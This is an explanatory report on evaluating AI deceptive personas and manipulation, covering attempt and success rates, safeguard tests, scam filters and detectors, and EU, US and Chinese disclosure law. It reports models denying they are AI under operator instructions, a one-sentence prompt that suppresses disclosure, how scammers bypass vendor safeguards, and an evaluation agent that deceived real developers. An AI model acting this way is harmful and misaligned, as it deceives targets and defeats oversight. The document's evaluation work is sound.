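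Akbulut and colleagues compared the two versions of the model on twelve outcomes, including these six, and found a significant difference in only three. They conclude that how often a model uses manipulative tactics doesn't reliably predict how well they work, and that evaluators should measure the two separately.

The recommendation is sound, but the evidence for the conclusion is weaker than the number of participants suggests. The researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations, where none of the four outcomes differed significantly. The three significant differences were all in the other two subjects and all favoured the model instructed to manipulate, but nobody knows how often it used the tactics there. Even on policy, the difference between 46 and 49 per cent is compatible with a true advantage of nearly 10 points for manipulation.

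The model was less likely to persuade participants when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned others or cast doubt on outside sources. These are only correlations. A model might appeal to guilt because a participant is already resisting, which would make the tactic look less effective than it is.

The count of tactics is uncertain. The automatic grader correctly labelled 95 per cent of clear examples, but it agreed with lay raters on only 57 per cent of harder ones. On a small sample of the harder examples, experts hardly agreed with either the grader or the lay raters. A deceptive persona is easier to count than an appeal to guilt, because it depends only on whether the model claims to be a real person.

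When the researchers ran the policy conversations with simulated participants, the rates of manipulative responses more than doubled, to 64.5 per cent with instructions to manipulate and 22.3 per cent with only a goal. Akbulut and colleagues think the simulated participants behaved differently from real ones, and note that simulation also allowed them to prompt the model more aggressively, which may have contributed. Either way, an evaluator who replaces people with models may change how often the model under test attempts manipulation, as well as how often it works. When the model's only task was to help a simulated participant decide, the rate was 1.9 per cent, so giving the model a side to argue probably accounts for much of the manipulation.

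### A design with three arms

An evaluator can avoid most of this confusion by running three arms that use the same definitions of an attempt and of success. The figures in the table's sample sentences are invented.

| Arm | What the evaluator tells the model | What the evaluator counts | Sentence the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | To run the persona, with the best prompt and scaffold from a pilot | Attempts, and targets who comply | "With the best setup found, the model got 40% of targets to install the app, compared with 20% for human partners." |
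| Refusal | To run the persona, in several different wordings | Attempts, direct refusals and indirect refusals, for each wording | "The released model attempted the deception in 10% of runs under a bare request and in 90% under the wording it accepted most often." |
| Propensity | To reach a goal, with a working honest route and no mention of deception | Runs in which the model presents a false identity | "Given this goal and a workable honest route, the model presented a false identity in 3% of runs." |

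In the capability arm, a developer should use a helpful-only version of the model. Outside evaluators who can't get one have to report the attempt rate next to the result. The targets should be volunteers who have agreed to some deception. If the model does badly, the team can report only that it found no setup in which the model did well, not that the model is incapable.

The refusal arm should use the released model with its normal safeguards. It needs no human targets, since the result depends on what the model attempts, not on whether anyone believes it. The request should be worded in different kinds of ways, such as a plain request, a fictional one and one that states a business goal without naming the deception. Reporting only the average across wordings would hide the most useful information, because a fraudster can keep trying until one works. Each wording needs several runs. If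 a model never attempts the deception in 100 runs, its true rate under that wording could still be as high as about 3 per cent.

The propensity arm is the hardest to build. If the honest route doesn't work, the model can only deceive or fail, and the result will overstate how often it deceives when honesty could also succeed. The evaluator should have a person complete the task honestly to confirm that it's possible. The system prompt should neither suggest deception nor forbid it. The goal-only condition in the Google DeepMind study gave the model a hidden agenda and told it not to deceive, so it measures how a model behaves under those instructions, not what it does when free to choose.

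*Emergent Persuasion* (2025) comes closer, with a test in which nobody asks the model to persuade. A simulated user expresses doubt about a claim, and a grader records whether the model tries to change the user's mind. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, made no such attempt in its first reply on plainly harmful subjects, even when the researchers altered its internal activity to push it towards an "evil" character. The test did not measure how persuasive the model would have been if it had tried.

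In the propensity arm, evaluators should also find out whether the model thought the target was real. The plausibility test by Smith and colleagues suggests that asking during the run could change the model's behaviour, so it is better to ask in replays that start from the end of the run. The answers don't prove what the model believed during the run, but evaluators should interpret a high attempt rate differently if the model calls the target a simulation in most replays.

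Multiplying the attempt rate from one arm by the success rate from another gives a valid overall rate only if the model deceives equally well in both arms. For example, a 10 per cent attempt rate under a bare request and 40 per cent success in the capability arm would give an overall rate of 4 per cent. But a reluctant model may drop hints that it is an AI, or attempt only the easiest targets. To find the overall rate for a particular wording, an evaluator has to test that wording on people, with enough runs to produce more than a handful of attempts.

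## Checking whether safeguards stop a persona

Someone who runs a deceptive persona on a commercial model has to get past several safeguards. The model may refuse the job, or accept it and then admit to being an AI when the target asks. If the model plays along, a filter may still block a message, a detector may recognise the scam from the whole conversation, or the developer may notice the account. If all of these fail, only the target's own checks remain. The safeguards fail for different reasons, so evaluators have to test each one separately. A fraudster who runs a downloaded model on their own machines avoids most of these safeguards, so even perfect test results would cover only part of the threat.

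### Refusing the job

A refusal test has to count both the harmful requests a model helps with and the harmless ones it turns down. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on single requests in seven languages, covering 16 areas of its usage policy. Through the API, the interface that outside developers build on, the model responded harmlessly to 96.3 per cent of the harmful requests and refused 0.09 per cent of the harmless ones. In Anthropic's own app, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, it responded harmlessly to 98.5 per cent of the harmful requests. Someone automating a persona would probably use the API with their own system prompt, so the API figure is more relevant. But that figure is an average over all 16 areas, so it doesn't measure how the model handles requests for a false identity.

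The remaining failures are a concern for persona evaluation because many involved requests presented as mock-ups, fiction or role-play, which is how an operator would naturally describe a persona. Even when Opus 5 refused to help with coordinated fake posting, it sometimes explained its reasons in enough detail to help the user anticipate how platforms detect such posting. Scoring only whether the model refused would miss this.

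Anthropic also runs a romance scam test before every launch. It told WIRED that Opus 5 behaved appropriately throughout 97 per cent of the simulated conversations (Greenberg, 2026, *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans*). WIRED had asked about the WhatsApp experiment, whose findings the researchers had sent to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in August 2025. Anthropic said the results didn't reflect its current safeguards, because the experiment used a Claude model from early 2025 that is no longer available. It said it had since added new fraud detection systems. OpenAI and Google did not respond to WIRED.

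The researchers answered that the 97 per cent probably applies to whole scams, including the appeal for a fake investment, and not to the weeks of friendly chat before it. Their interpretation fits Anthropic's description of a romance-scam test of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, as designed to escalate. This matters because a model that chats warmly for a month and refuses at the first mention of cryptocurrency has already given the scammer most of the help they need. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing how often the model stops helping before anyone mentions money.

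### Admitting to being an AI

If a model agrees to play a persona, the next safeguard is self-disclosure. Gressel and colleagues gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 the system prompt from their WhatsApp agent, which told the model to maintain a human persona. They asked each model five questions that an ordinary person might ask, 20 times each in separate sessions. The questions ranged from "Are you a bot?" to a demand that the model admit the truth because deceiving people is unethical. No model disclosed that it was an AI in any of its 100 answers.

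None of the 100 answers was honest, but they came from only five wordings of the question, and repeating a wording mostly shows how consistently a model answers it. If the five were a random sample of what people ask, the result would be compatible with honest answers to as many as 45 per cent of all wordings. The test also used a single persona prompt, so it provides no evidence about other personas.

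How often a model discloses that it is an AI can depend on its persona. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) asked models to explain their expertise, without directly asking whether they were AIs. The models mentioned being an AI in at least 99.8 per cent of responses under neutral instructions, but in only 36.2 per cent when playing a professional. Some models disclosed it 55 to 69 percentage points more often as a financial adviser than as a neurosurgeon.

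Still, a fraudster needs only one prompt that works, and Gressel and colleagues found one for all three models. Their test is good evidence of a weakness, but it doesn't reliably show how often models disclose in general.

The UK AI Security Institute collected a much wider range of questions for *RealityTest* (2026). In an online survey, 784 people from 49 countries read scenarios such as a chat with a dating match, then wrote or spoke what they would say next to find out whether their conversation partner was an AI. Only 31 per cent of the responses asked directly. Others asked about the partner's life (18 per cent), requested something like a video call (11 per cent) or tried a known trick against AI systems (3 per cent). The other 37 per cent didn't explicitly test the partner, partly because some participants misunderstood the task and others would have checked elsewhere or ended the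 chat.

The researchers asked 17 text models and 6 speech models the direct questions while the models played roles with no instructions about disclosure. The text models' disclosure rates ranged from 8 to 92 per cent. Question wording accounted for 26 per cent of the variation in the text results, compared with 18 per cent for the choice of model. An evaluator who used a different set of five questions could therefore have reached quite different conclusions about the same model.

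*Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026), also from the institute, tested six text models with 20 English questions under 35 system prompts. Both projects varied how strongly the system prompt discouraged disclosure.

| What the system prompt said | Gausen and colleagues, six text models | *RealityTest*, its three best text and three best speech models |
|---|---|---|
| No role | Nearly 100% for most models | 75–91% |
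| A role to play | Under 50% for most models | 52–78% |
| A role, and never to admit being an AI | Below 1.5% | 3–27% |

An operator can therefore suppress most self-disclosure with one sentence. Gausen and colleagues tried adding an instruction to always disclose when asked, but disclosure stayed below 25 per cent when the prompt also told the model to hide that it was an AI. These results show that companies that build on a model can at present remove disclosure, which conflicts with the researchers' argument that disclosure should be part of the model's behaviour because companies can't remove it as they can a label on a screen. They suggest training models to treat disclosure as a fixed rule that no system prompt can override. A test of that training should use suppression prompts that weren't used in training.

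These tests mostly used models that developers have since replaced. The team behind the WhatsApp experiment has tested newer ones, and Greenberg reports the results. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro never admitted to being an AI, but OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 did when they were told that using AI to deceive people was unethical and were ordered to admit what they were. When they were only asked whether they were an AI or a bot, ChatGPT admitted it in fewer than half of conversations and Claude never did.

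Greenberg doesn't report the number of trials, so readers can't judge how precise these results are. They do show that wording still matters, and that newer models from two of the three companies disclose that they are AI in situations where the older ones never did. The results also weaken Anthropic's reply, because Opus 5 still denied being an AI when asked the plainest question. The company's point about the model's age is still fair for the week of conversation, which nobody has repeated with Opus 5.

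*Human Deception*, a test from the AI evaluation software company LatticeFlow, also covers users who never ask whether they are talking to an AI. In one track, the user asks directly about the model's identity. In the other, the user implies that they think a person is replying, for example by expressing relief at not having reached a bot, and then asks for ordinary help. A judge model labels each reply as transparent, directly deceptive or indirectly deceptive (going along with the user's mistake).

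The second track covers a common situation, but LatticeFlow's headline score is the share of transparent replies across all prompts in both tracks. If the tracks had equal numbers of prompts, a model that is always honest when asked but never corrects a mistaken user would score 0.5, the same as a model that is honest half the time in both. Evaluators should therefore report the tracks separately. LatticeFlow also tests a model in an ordinary assistant role, which doesn't show whether it would stay honest if an operator told it to lie.

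### Filters that read one message at a time

A message filter is separate software that checks individual messages for prohibited content. Gressel and colleagues tested three filters available to developers: Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective API. For ethical reasons they couldn't send real victims' conversations to these services, so they had GPT-4.1 write 250 dialogues of each type.

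Each romance-baiting dialogue covered seven days, with 30 to 50 turns a day, and ended before the financial exploitation began. GPT-4.1 checked that the dialogues contained the expected tactics, and three experts on these scams reviewed 40 per cent of the dialogues. A dialogue counted as flagged if a filter flagged any of its messages.

| Dialogues | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI Moderation | Google Perspective |
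|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% flagged (no flags wrong) | 0% | 0% |
| E-commerce scam | 75.6% flagged (2.65% of flags wrong) | 0% | 0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% flagged (all wrong) | 18.8% flagged (all wrong) | 1.6% flagged (all wrong) |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% flagged (all wrong) | 0.4% flagged (all wrong) | 0% |

The figures in brackets are the share of flags that were wrong. The paper calls this a false positive rate, but that term normally means the share of harmless conversations that a filter flags. For e-commerce scams, five of Llama Guard 3's 189 flags were wrong, or 2.65 per cent. For ordinary chats, the paper reports "100%" because Llama Guard and OpenAI's tool each flagged one chat, and both flags were wrong. Each filter's false positive rate in the usual sense was 1 in 250, or 0.4 per cent.

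The researchers counted OpenAI's 47 flags on romance-baiting dialogues as wrong because, although the dialogues were scams, the tool had flagged innocent messages in them. For example, it classified an affectionate remark about someone's awkwardness as harassment.

OpenAI's tool flagged 47 romance-baiting dialogues but only one ordinary chat. Even wrong flags could be a useful warning if scams received more of them than ordinary chats. But length alone could explain the difference if the ordinary chats were much shorter than the romance-baiting dialogues, which had roughly 280 turns each. A tool that wrongly flagged one turn in 1,300 would flag about 19 per cent of dialogues that long but less than 1 per cent of ten-turn chats. Evaluators should compare conversations of equal length.

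Llama Guard caught nearly all the tax scams, which use threats and urgency, but correctly identified none of the romance-baiting. This is the most informative result, because the other two tools, which mainly detect abusive language, missed every tax scam as well, so their failure isn't specific to romance-baiting. A fraudster would leave out an optional filter, so the result is mainly useful as a warning to model developers who might rely on similar technology. It doesn't show what their internal systems would catch.

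### Reading the whole conversation

A stricter message filter wouldn't solve the problem. Friends and scammers both ask how someone slept, so the question is almost no evidence of a scam, and a filter strict enough to block it would also block most conversations between friends. The pattern of messages over time is better evidence. Gressel and colleagues propose detectors that look for signs such as intimacy that grows unusually fast, followed by talk of money, but they didn't test one.

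A model's developer may see only part of the pattern such a detector would need. The WhatsApp scaffold, for example, sent the model only summaries of earlier days, so a detector would have had to work from fragments. More seriously, the developer may never see the conversation turn to money. Yisroel Mirsky, one of the researchers, told WIRED that handing the victim to a human scammer at the end "completely bypasses any vendor safeguards". The messaging service carries both the model's conversation and the human scammer's, but scammers move promising targets to encrypted apps, partly to avoid detection by social media platforms.

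A developer's detector would therefore have to recognise the scam from the friendly stage alone. An evaluator could test one on conversations from scams that developers have already uncovered, cutting each conversation off before any request. The harmless comparison set should include long online friendships, dating chats and companion role-play, because a detector could too easily tell a scam from a conversation about tax returns. The evaluator should report how many scams the detector caught by each day, since detection on day 30 is of little use if the syndicate takes over on day 20.

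Many of a detector's mistakes would affect people who use AI companions. If 1,000 of a million intimate conversations were deceptive, a detector that caught 90 per cent of these and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the rest would flag 900 conversations correctly and 9,990 wrongly. About 92 per cent of its flags would be wrong. For even half to be right, it could wrongly flag only about 0.09 per cent of harmless conversations.

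How much a flag harms a role-play user depends on what happens next. Closing the account would take away a character the user may be attached to, and a manual review would let a stranger read their intimate messages. A less drastic response is for the model to drop the role only when the user asks what it is. Gausen and colleagues recommend this as the general rule because it leaves role-play users undisturbed until they want an answer. They also let a model keep up a role, such as someone's girlfriend, as long as it doesn't claim to be human. But dropping the role only when asked doesn't protect targets who never ask.

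No detector can fully solve the problem by reading conversations, because some deceptions, like the dating-app studio's, don't show in the messages.

### Watching the account

Account-level monitoring can use evidence from outside any one conversation, such as the number of personas an account runs, similar instructions across accounts, or claims to an app's customers that they will be talking to real people. Such monitoring is the most promising way to catch an operation like the dating-app studio's.

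Developers' monitoring is hard to evaluate from outside. Anthropic told WIRED that it had new systems for detecting fraud but gave no figures for how well they work. Developers' reports of operations they have closed show that monitoring sometimes succeeds, but not what share of operations it catches, because nobody knows how many went unnoticed. A rise in closed accounts could result from better detection or more fraud.

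A developer could measure its detection rate by letting outside testers open ordinary accounts and run deceptive personas against simulated targets, without telling the monitoring team which accounts are theirs. The developer would then report how many of these accounts the team caught and how many messages each had sent before it was caught. Catching 15 of 20 accounts would be compatible with a true detection rate from 53 to 89 per cent, so a useful test would need more accounts. Testers should also run genuine companion apps from some accounts to find out how often the team closes those accounts by mistake.

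It is already normal in other fields for outsiders to test safeguards by attacking them. Anthropic had one company spend about 100 hours looking for ways around Opus 5's cyber safeguards, and reported in the model's system card that the company completed one of the prohibited tasks. The card's refusal results exclude the monitoring that Anthropic applies to its products, so they may understate how well the full system protects people, but they don't show by how much.

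### What the target can check

When every other safeguard fails, the target can still question the persona, most obviously by asking whether it is an AI. But a denial is weak evidence that the persona is human. The best models in *RealityTest* disclosed that they were AIs 3 to 27 per cent of the time when instructed to hide it. At those rates, if real people never claim to be AIs, a target who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a match is an AI should lower that estimate only to between 42 and 49 per cent after a denial. In practice, people may take a denial as proof that the match is human, as one WhatsApp volunteer did.

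An agreed safe phrase that every model must answer honestly would make the check simpler. Gausen and colleagues rejected this idea because inexperienced users wouldn't know the phrase, and attackers would know which response to train out of a model.

Gressel and colleagues suggest giving a suspicious partner a task that people do better than models, such as some counting or spatial reasoning problems. They didn't test this either, and such tasks may stop working as models improve. An operator could also have a person answer some of the challenges. Evaluators would therefore need to repeat the test on each new generation of models, using a scaffold that can pass challenges to a person. They should also give the task to real people, since some will fail it or take offence.

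Fear of giving offence may also stop people from using a check. In *RealityTest*, participants were less likely to ask directly in dating scenarios, probably because a real match might feel insulted. Others never become suspicious enough to use one. According to Greenberg, only one volunteer in the WhatsApp experiment worked out unaided that a partner was an AI. Evaluators should therefore measure both how often targets use a check without prompting and how well it works when they do. If a check exposes 90 per cent of personas when used, but only one target in ten uses it, it will expose 9 per cent of personas overall.

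## What laws and company thresholds can take from the results

Few people question a convincing persona, so lawmakers have put most of the duty to disclose an AI on the companies that supply it. Anyone can see whether a required notice is missing from a screen, but to prove manipulation, a regulator has to show what somebody believed, did and lost. Persona evaluations are therefore much better evidence under some rules than under others.

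### Europe's duty to disclose an AI

Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The Article 50(1) duty took effect on 2 August 2026. The EU's Omnibus, a July 2026 regulation, did not delay it. The Omnibus did postpone other parts of the Act, including a separate duty to put machine-readable marks on AI output, but a target reading a message wouldn't see those marks.

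The European Commission explains how it interprets the duty in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission approved their content on 20 July but left formal adoption until the translations were ready (European Commission, 2026).

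A regulator can check compliance with most of the duty without a persona evaluation. One clear notice before the first message is usually enough, but a line in the terms and conditions or a vague word such as "assistant" is not. The Commission expects reminders from products such as AI companions, whose users may grow attached. It also expects a system to disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks, or when the conversation suggests the person thinks it is human. LatticeFlow's test covers both of these situations.

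The best measure of compliance with a disclosure rule is how often the finished product discloses that it is an AI when asked in many different wordings, with the operator's own system prompt in place. If it answers 300 varied questions and is honest every time, its true failure rate is probably no higher than about 1 per cent. A high rate of passing for human in tests is not evidence of a breach, because the product may still carry a clear label.

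The duty does not cover the use of AI that scam insiders described most often. When a worker in a compound copies a reply from ChatGPT and sends it, the victim is not interacting directly with an AI. The dating-app studio is different because Claude ran its personas and no person drafted the messages. If the apps reached people in the EU, the studio would probably count as the provider, since it put the service into operation. A studio that has advertised its service as fully human is unlikely to add the notice voluntarily, so enforcing the duty depends on someone catching it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

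A fraudster who runs somebody else's finished system is a deployer rather than a provider, and deployers must label deepfakes. In its *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the European Commission says deepfakes include realistic images of people who could plausibly exist, so a generated selfie of an invented suitor would probably need a label. The suitor's messages wouldn't need one, because the labelling duty for text covers only text published to inform the public on matters of public interest.

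Persona evaluations depend on withholding the notice that Article 50 requires. The guidelines exempt systems that researchers develop and use solely for science. Their example is a study of whether people can tell an AI from a human in spoken conversation, which is essentially a persona evaluation. Ethics and data protection rules still apply. A company that tests an unfinished product on the public has less protection, because the Act's exemption for testing before release does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

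Agents are a harder case, since their provider may not know whom they will contact. The Commission wants agents to disclose that they are artificial and whom they act for, wherever contact with a person is reasonably likely. Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series* objects that the guidelines go beyond the Act by covering agents merely *capable* of interacting with people, not just systems *intended* to. If a court agreed, an agent built to write code might be exempt even if it sometimes wrote to strangers. An evaluator can measure compliance in open-ended tasks by counting how many of an agent's first messages to a person reveal what it is.

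### Europe's ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the same Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some manipulative systems outright. It binds both providers and deployers. A regulator has to establish four things:

- someone marketed, supplied or used an AI system;
- the system used subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
- the techniques aimed to distort people's behaviour, or had that effect, by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and so led them to a decision they would not otherwise have made;
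- the decision caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to.

The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* also require a plausible causal link between the techniques, the distorted behaviour and the harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. The Omnibus left this ban unchanged but added bans on AI-generated intimate images of people who have not consented and on child sexual abuse material. According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), the new bans apply from 2 December 2026.

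The WhatsApp experiment shows that a persona evaluation can prove little of what the ban requires. The agent used a false identity, which is a deceptive technique. But the experiment had no comparison group who knew about the model, so it can't show that the deception changed anyone's decision. Installing a harmless app also causes no significant harm. A regulator would need evidence from real cases, such as victims' losses. The operator's instructions could also help, because a system whose objective is to distort behaviour can fall under the ban before anyone has lost money.

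Persuasion alone does not breach the ban. In the Commission's description, quoted by DLA Piper (2025), lawful persuasion may appeal to emotion as well as reason but explains the system's objectives and how it works. Freshfields reports that one of the Commission's examples of a deceptive technique is a chatbot that imitates the voice of a friend or relative. A chatbot posing as an invented lover does not imitate a real person, but it also fits the general description of false information meant to deceive people and influence their behaviour.

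Safeguard tests may matter more here than compliance rates. The Commission expects providers not to release systems that are reasonably likely to behave in a prohibited way or to be directly used in one. It also asks them to build in effective and verifiable safeguards against foreseeable misuse, as far as is feasible and proportionate. A provider that knew its product would help a romance scammer keep up weeks of friendly chat would need to show what it had done to guard against this.

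### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

Some of the Act's rules, unlike Article 50, apply to models themselves. Developers can voluntarily follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with those rules. Its safety chapter covers only models that pose "systemic risk", meaning risk from the most capable models that could have a significant impact across the EU. Following the Code doesn't conclusively prove compliance, and the Omnibus describes such codes as having limited legal effect.

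Harmful manipulation is one of four systemic risks that signatories must always assess. The full text, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines it as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs by "targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". The text singles out conversations over many turns and people who don't know they are being influenced. Deceptive personas fit that description well. It is less clear whether thousands of separate romance scams count as targeting a large population, though the dating-app studio's reach suggests that one-to-one deception can operate on a scale that should count.

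The Code also sets standards for the tests. Evaluators must try to draw out a model's full capabilities, with at least as much skill as the people likely to misuse it. They must also test how well its safeguards hold up under attack, and have access to a version with as few safeguards as possible. Signs of a sound result include a large enough sample and adequate statistical power, both of which would be hard to show in a study that 22 participants completed.

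The Code suggests that evaluators need at least 20 business days for most systemic risks. That is plenty of time to test short chats, but it leaves little time for recruitment and analysis if the persona has to last for weeks. A developer can also skip outside evaluation if it has shown that the model is similarly safe to an earlier one, or if it looks for qualified evaluators and finds none.

Signatories must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. They must report serious harm to health or property within 15 days of learning that their model was involved. These reports could provide evidence of harm that tests on volunteers can't. But developers have to discover the harm first, which is difficult when a syndicate hands its victims to human staff before asking for money.

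### American and Chinese rules

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 50. The Federal Trade Commission's impersonation rule, in force since April 2024, prohibits falsely posing as a government body or a business, or claiming a false affiliation with one. It covers a persona that claims to work for a real bank, but not one that only pretends to be a private individual with an invented job. In February 2024 the agency proposed extending the rule to cover impersonating individuals. Ordinary fraud law already covers romance scams, whether or not an AI writes the messages. The most useful measure for the impersonation rule is how often a persona falsely claims an official or business role, which an evaluator can count from transcripts.

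State laws come closer to what persona evaluations measure.

| Law | Whom it binds | When it applies | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's bot law (in force since July 2019) | People who use bots to communicate online with someone in California | The user intends to mislead someone about the bot's artificial identity, in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote | The operator's instructions, and whether the bot disclosed what it was |
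| California's companion chatbot law (January 2026) | Operators of companion platforms | A reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot is human | The share of ordinary users who believe it is human |
| New York's AI companion law (November 2025) | Operators of AI companions | At the start of an interaction, and at least every three hours if it continues | Logs of the notices |
| Utah's AI disclosure law (2024, narrowed in 2025) | Businesses using generative AI in consumer transactions | The consumer clearly asks whether they are dealing with an AI | How often the system discloses when asked directly |

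Of the four laws, only California's companion law treats something like a pass rate as direct evidence. The users in such a test should resemble the product's real users and see its normal screen. Judges in a Turing test are a poor substitute because they know that one of their partners is a machine. California's older law depends on intent, so even a perfect pass rate would not prove a violation without evidence of what the operator intended.

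China's rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026. The public draft, which the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, released in December 2025, covered services that simulate a human personality and interact emotionally with people in mainland China. It would have required providers to tell users prominently that they were dealing with an AI, repeat the reminder when someone seemed to be growing dependent, and suggest a break after two hours of continuous use. An evaluator could use scripted accounts to test the initial notice and the break suggestion. The repeated reminder is harder to test because someone first has to decide which behaviour counts as a sign of dependence. The draft would not have covered a Chinese studio whose customers were all abroad.

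### What companies choose to track

AI companies also set their own thresholds, at which they promise stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches the critical level for manipulation if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, in a way that would reasonably result in additional expected harm at severe scale. The company said the new level put its research on manipulation into practice.

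This threshold doesn't specify how much change is substantial. In the company's own experiment, a model with a hidden goal got people to change sides on a policy more often than information cards did, by 15 percentage points. Readers can't tell from the framework whether a gap that size would matter if the stakes were high. For outsiders to be able to check the threshold, it would need to specify the setting, the comparison group and the size of the effect.

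OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The framework is the policy under which it tests models for severe risks before release. Its revised criteria require, among other things, that a risk be measurable, severe and "net new". OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its ban on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

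Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics, objected in Fortune that OpenAI's decision ignored context, since persuasion may be very dangerous for children or people who know little about AI. Another problem is that investigations find misuse only after it has begun. The decision has some logic, because the framework is about catastrophes and fraud usually harms one victim at a time. But a risk can be too small for a catastrophe policy and still be worth measuring before release. OpenAI could publish results from persona tests without treating them as a reason to stop a launch.

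Anthropic also leaves persuasion largely outside its catastrophe policy. The May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy had capability thresholds for weapons and automated AI research, but none for persuasion. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The company deals with deceptive personas mainly through its usage policy, which prohibits fraud, and through tests it runs before each launch, such as romance-scam conversations. The main criticism of these tests is that outsiders can't tell how much friendly chat a model produces before it refuses.

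Anthropic has a stricter rule on disclosure. Under the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Claude should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, even if an operator wants it to. Anthropic's training has not yet achieved this, since Claude Opus 5 denied being an AI in tests reported by WIRED.

### Does a capable model need restricting?

Someone who learns that a model can sustain a persona for a week may conclude that its developer should restrict it. That conclusion needs evidence that the restriction would prevent harm:

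harm prevented = harm with the model available − harm with the best remaining alternative

Suppose a fraud ring would deceive 100 people a month with human staff, 130 with a commercial model and 125 with a free model on its own computers. Restricting the commercial model would prevent 5 deceptions a month, not 30 or 130, because the ring would switch to the free model.

Researchers have little evidence for either comparison. The WhatsApp experiment had no professional scammers as a human baseline, and nobody has repeated it with an open model, although Llama models did fairly well in shorter tests. Repeating it with an open model would be one of the most useful tests for a regulator, because it would show how much a fraudster would lose by switching to one.

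A developer should act even if fraudsters could turn to other models. If every company waited for the others, none would restrict anything, and a fraudster may lack the computing equipment and technical skill to run a free model. But the case for acting depends on the restriction proposed. Closing accounts that run hundreds of false profiles barely affects honest users. Banning human-sounding characters would also remove companions, games and fiction whose users know what they are talking to, so it would need much stronger evidence of harm.

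### Should disclosure be impossible to switch off?

Tests show that an operator can suppress most self-disclosure with one sentence. To justify requiring developers to make disclosure impossible to switch off, a lawmaker also needs reasons to think that developers are the right party to act, that a fixed rule would survive tampering, and that enough of the people targeted would benefit.

European law currently puts the transparency duty on whoever provides the finished system. As the Commission reads Article 50, an operator who instructs a product to deny being an AI would be in breach. The Commission encourages model developers to build in transparency measures but says that Article 50 does not explicitly apply to them. There is a sensible reason to extend the duty to model developers, who can still act when the operator is a criminal. This reason is weaker for open models, since anyone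 with the right skills can train such measures out of a downloaded copy.

The Omnibus's new ban on AI-generated intimate images could be a template for a rule against models denying that they are AI. The ban applies to a supplier if its system lacks adequate safeguards and such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification. Under a similar rule for denials, the suppression tests would be strong evidence that many models produce such denials foreseeably and reproducibly. The existing ban covers only sexual images and abuse material, so regulators can't apply it to personas.

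The benefit could also be modest, since many targets never ask whether they are talking to an AI. The rule would need exceptions for research with informed volunteers and for authorised police work, and fraudsters could pretend to qualify for them.

A realistic rule would set a maximum failure rate for models told to hide that they are AI, including through instructions the developer hasn't seen before. No current model meets a standard of "impossible", and no finite test could confirm that one did.

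### What an incident without safeguards shows about products

The UK AI Security Institute had switched off the usual cyber filters on the agent that deceived real software developers in July 2026. A rule for public products would therefore need evidence that the versions people can buy behave the same way often enough to matter.

The incident is still relevant even though the filters were missing. They were designed to stop hacking, and they might have blocked the malicious code but still let the agent open a false account or write to a stranger. Replays with the filters on would show which of these steps a product would still take. The replays should also use ordinary tasks, because few customers tell an agent that it is in a hacking competition. If false identities appeared in 1 of 1,000 ordinary runs, a popular product could still create many of them, so a rate too low for a small test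 to detect could justify a rule.

The Code of Practice asks developers to examine a model with few safeguards, to learn what it might do, and then to test separately how well the safeguards work. The incident contributes to the first assessment. It also supports rules for evaluators much more directly than rules for products, because the problem was an evaluator with no filters and an open internet connection.

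### Who answers for an evaluator's agent

An AI agent is not a legal person, so nobody can sue or prosecute it. When it deceives an outsider, responsibility has to fall on the people or organisations behind it. Neither the AI Act nor the Commission's guidelines settle which of them would have to compensate the outsider.

Under the Act, a system's deployer is the organisation that decides whether and how to use it. Employees who follow that organisation's instructions are not separate deployers. The evaluator fits the description of a deployer better than the model's developer does. If the evaluator also built the agent and put it into service for its own use, it could be the provider too and have the duty to disclose. The research exemption might remove that duty, but not liability under other laws. The guidelines on prohibited practices leave compensation to national law and to EU rules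 such as those on defective products.

The Act might not have covered the July incident. It can apply to providers outside the EU when people in the EU use their system's output, but the Commission says that incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use should not be enough by itself. An evaluator that gives an agent open internet access after July 2026 will find it harder to call contact with people in the EU unforeseeable.

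Under national law, criminal fraud generally requires dishonesty, so an evaluator who neither wanted nor expected the deception would probably not be guilty of it. A negligence claim is more plausible, but the deceived outsider would typically have to show that the evaluator owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions, and caused them a loss that the law recognises. The institute has found no evidence that the July incident caused real-world harm, so a claim might fail for lack of damage even if the precautions were poor.

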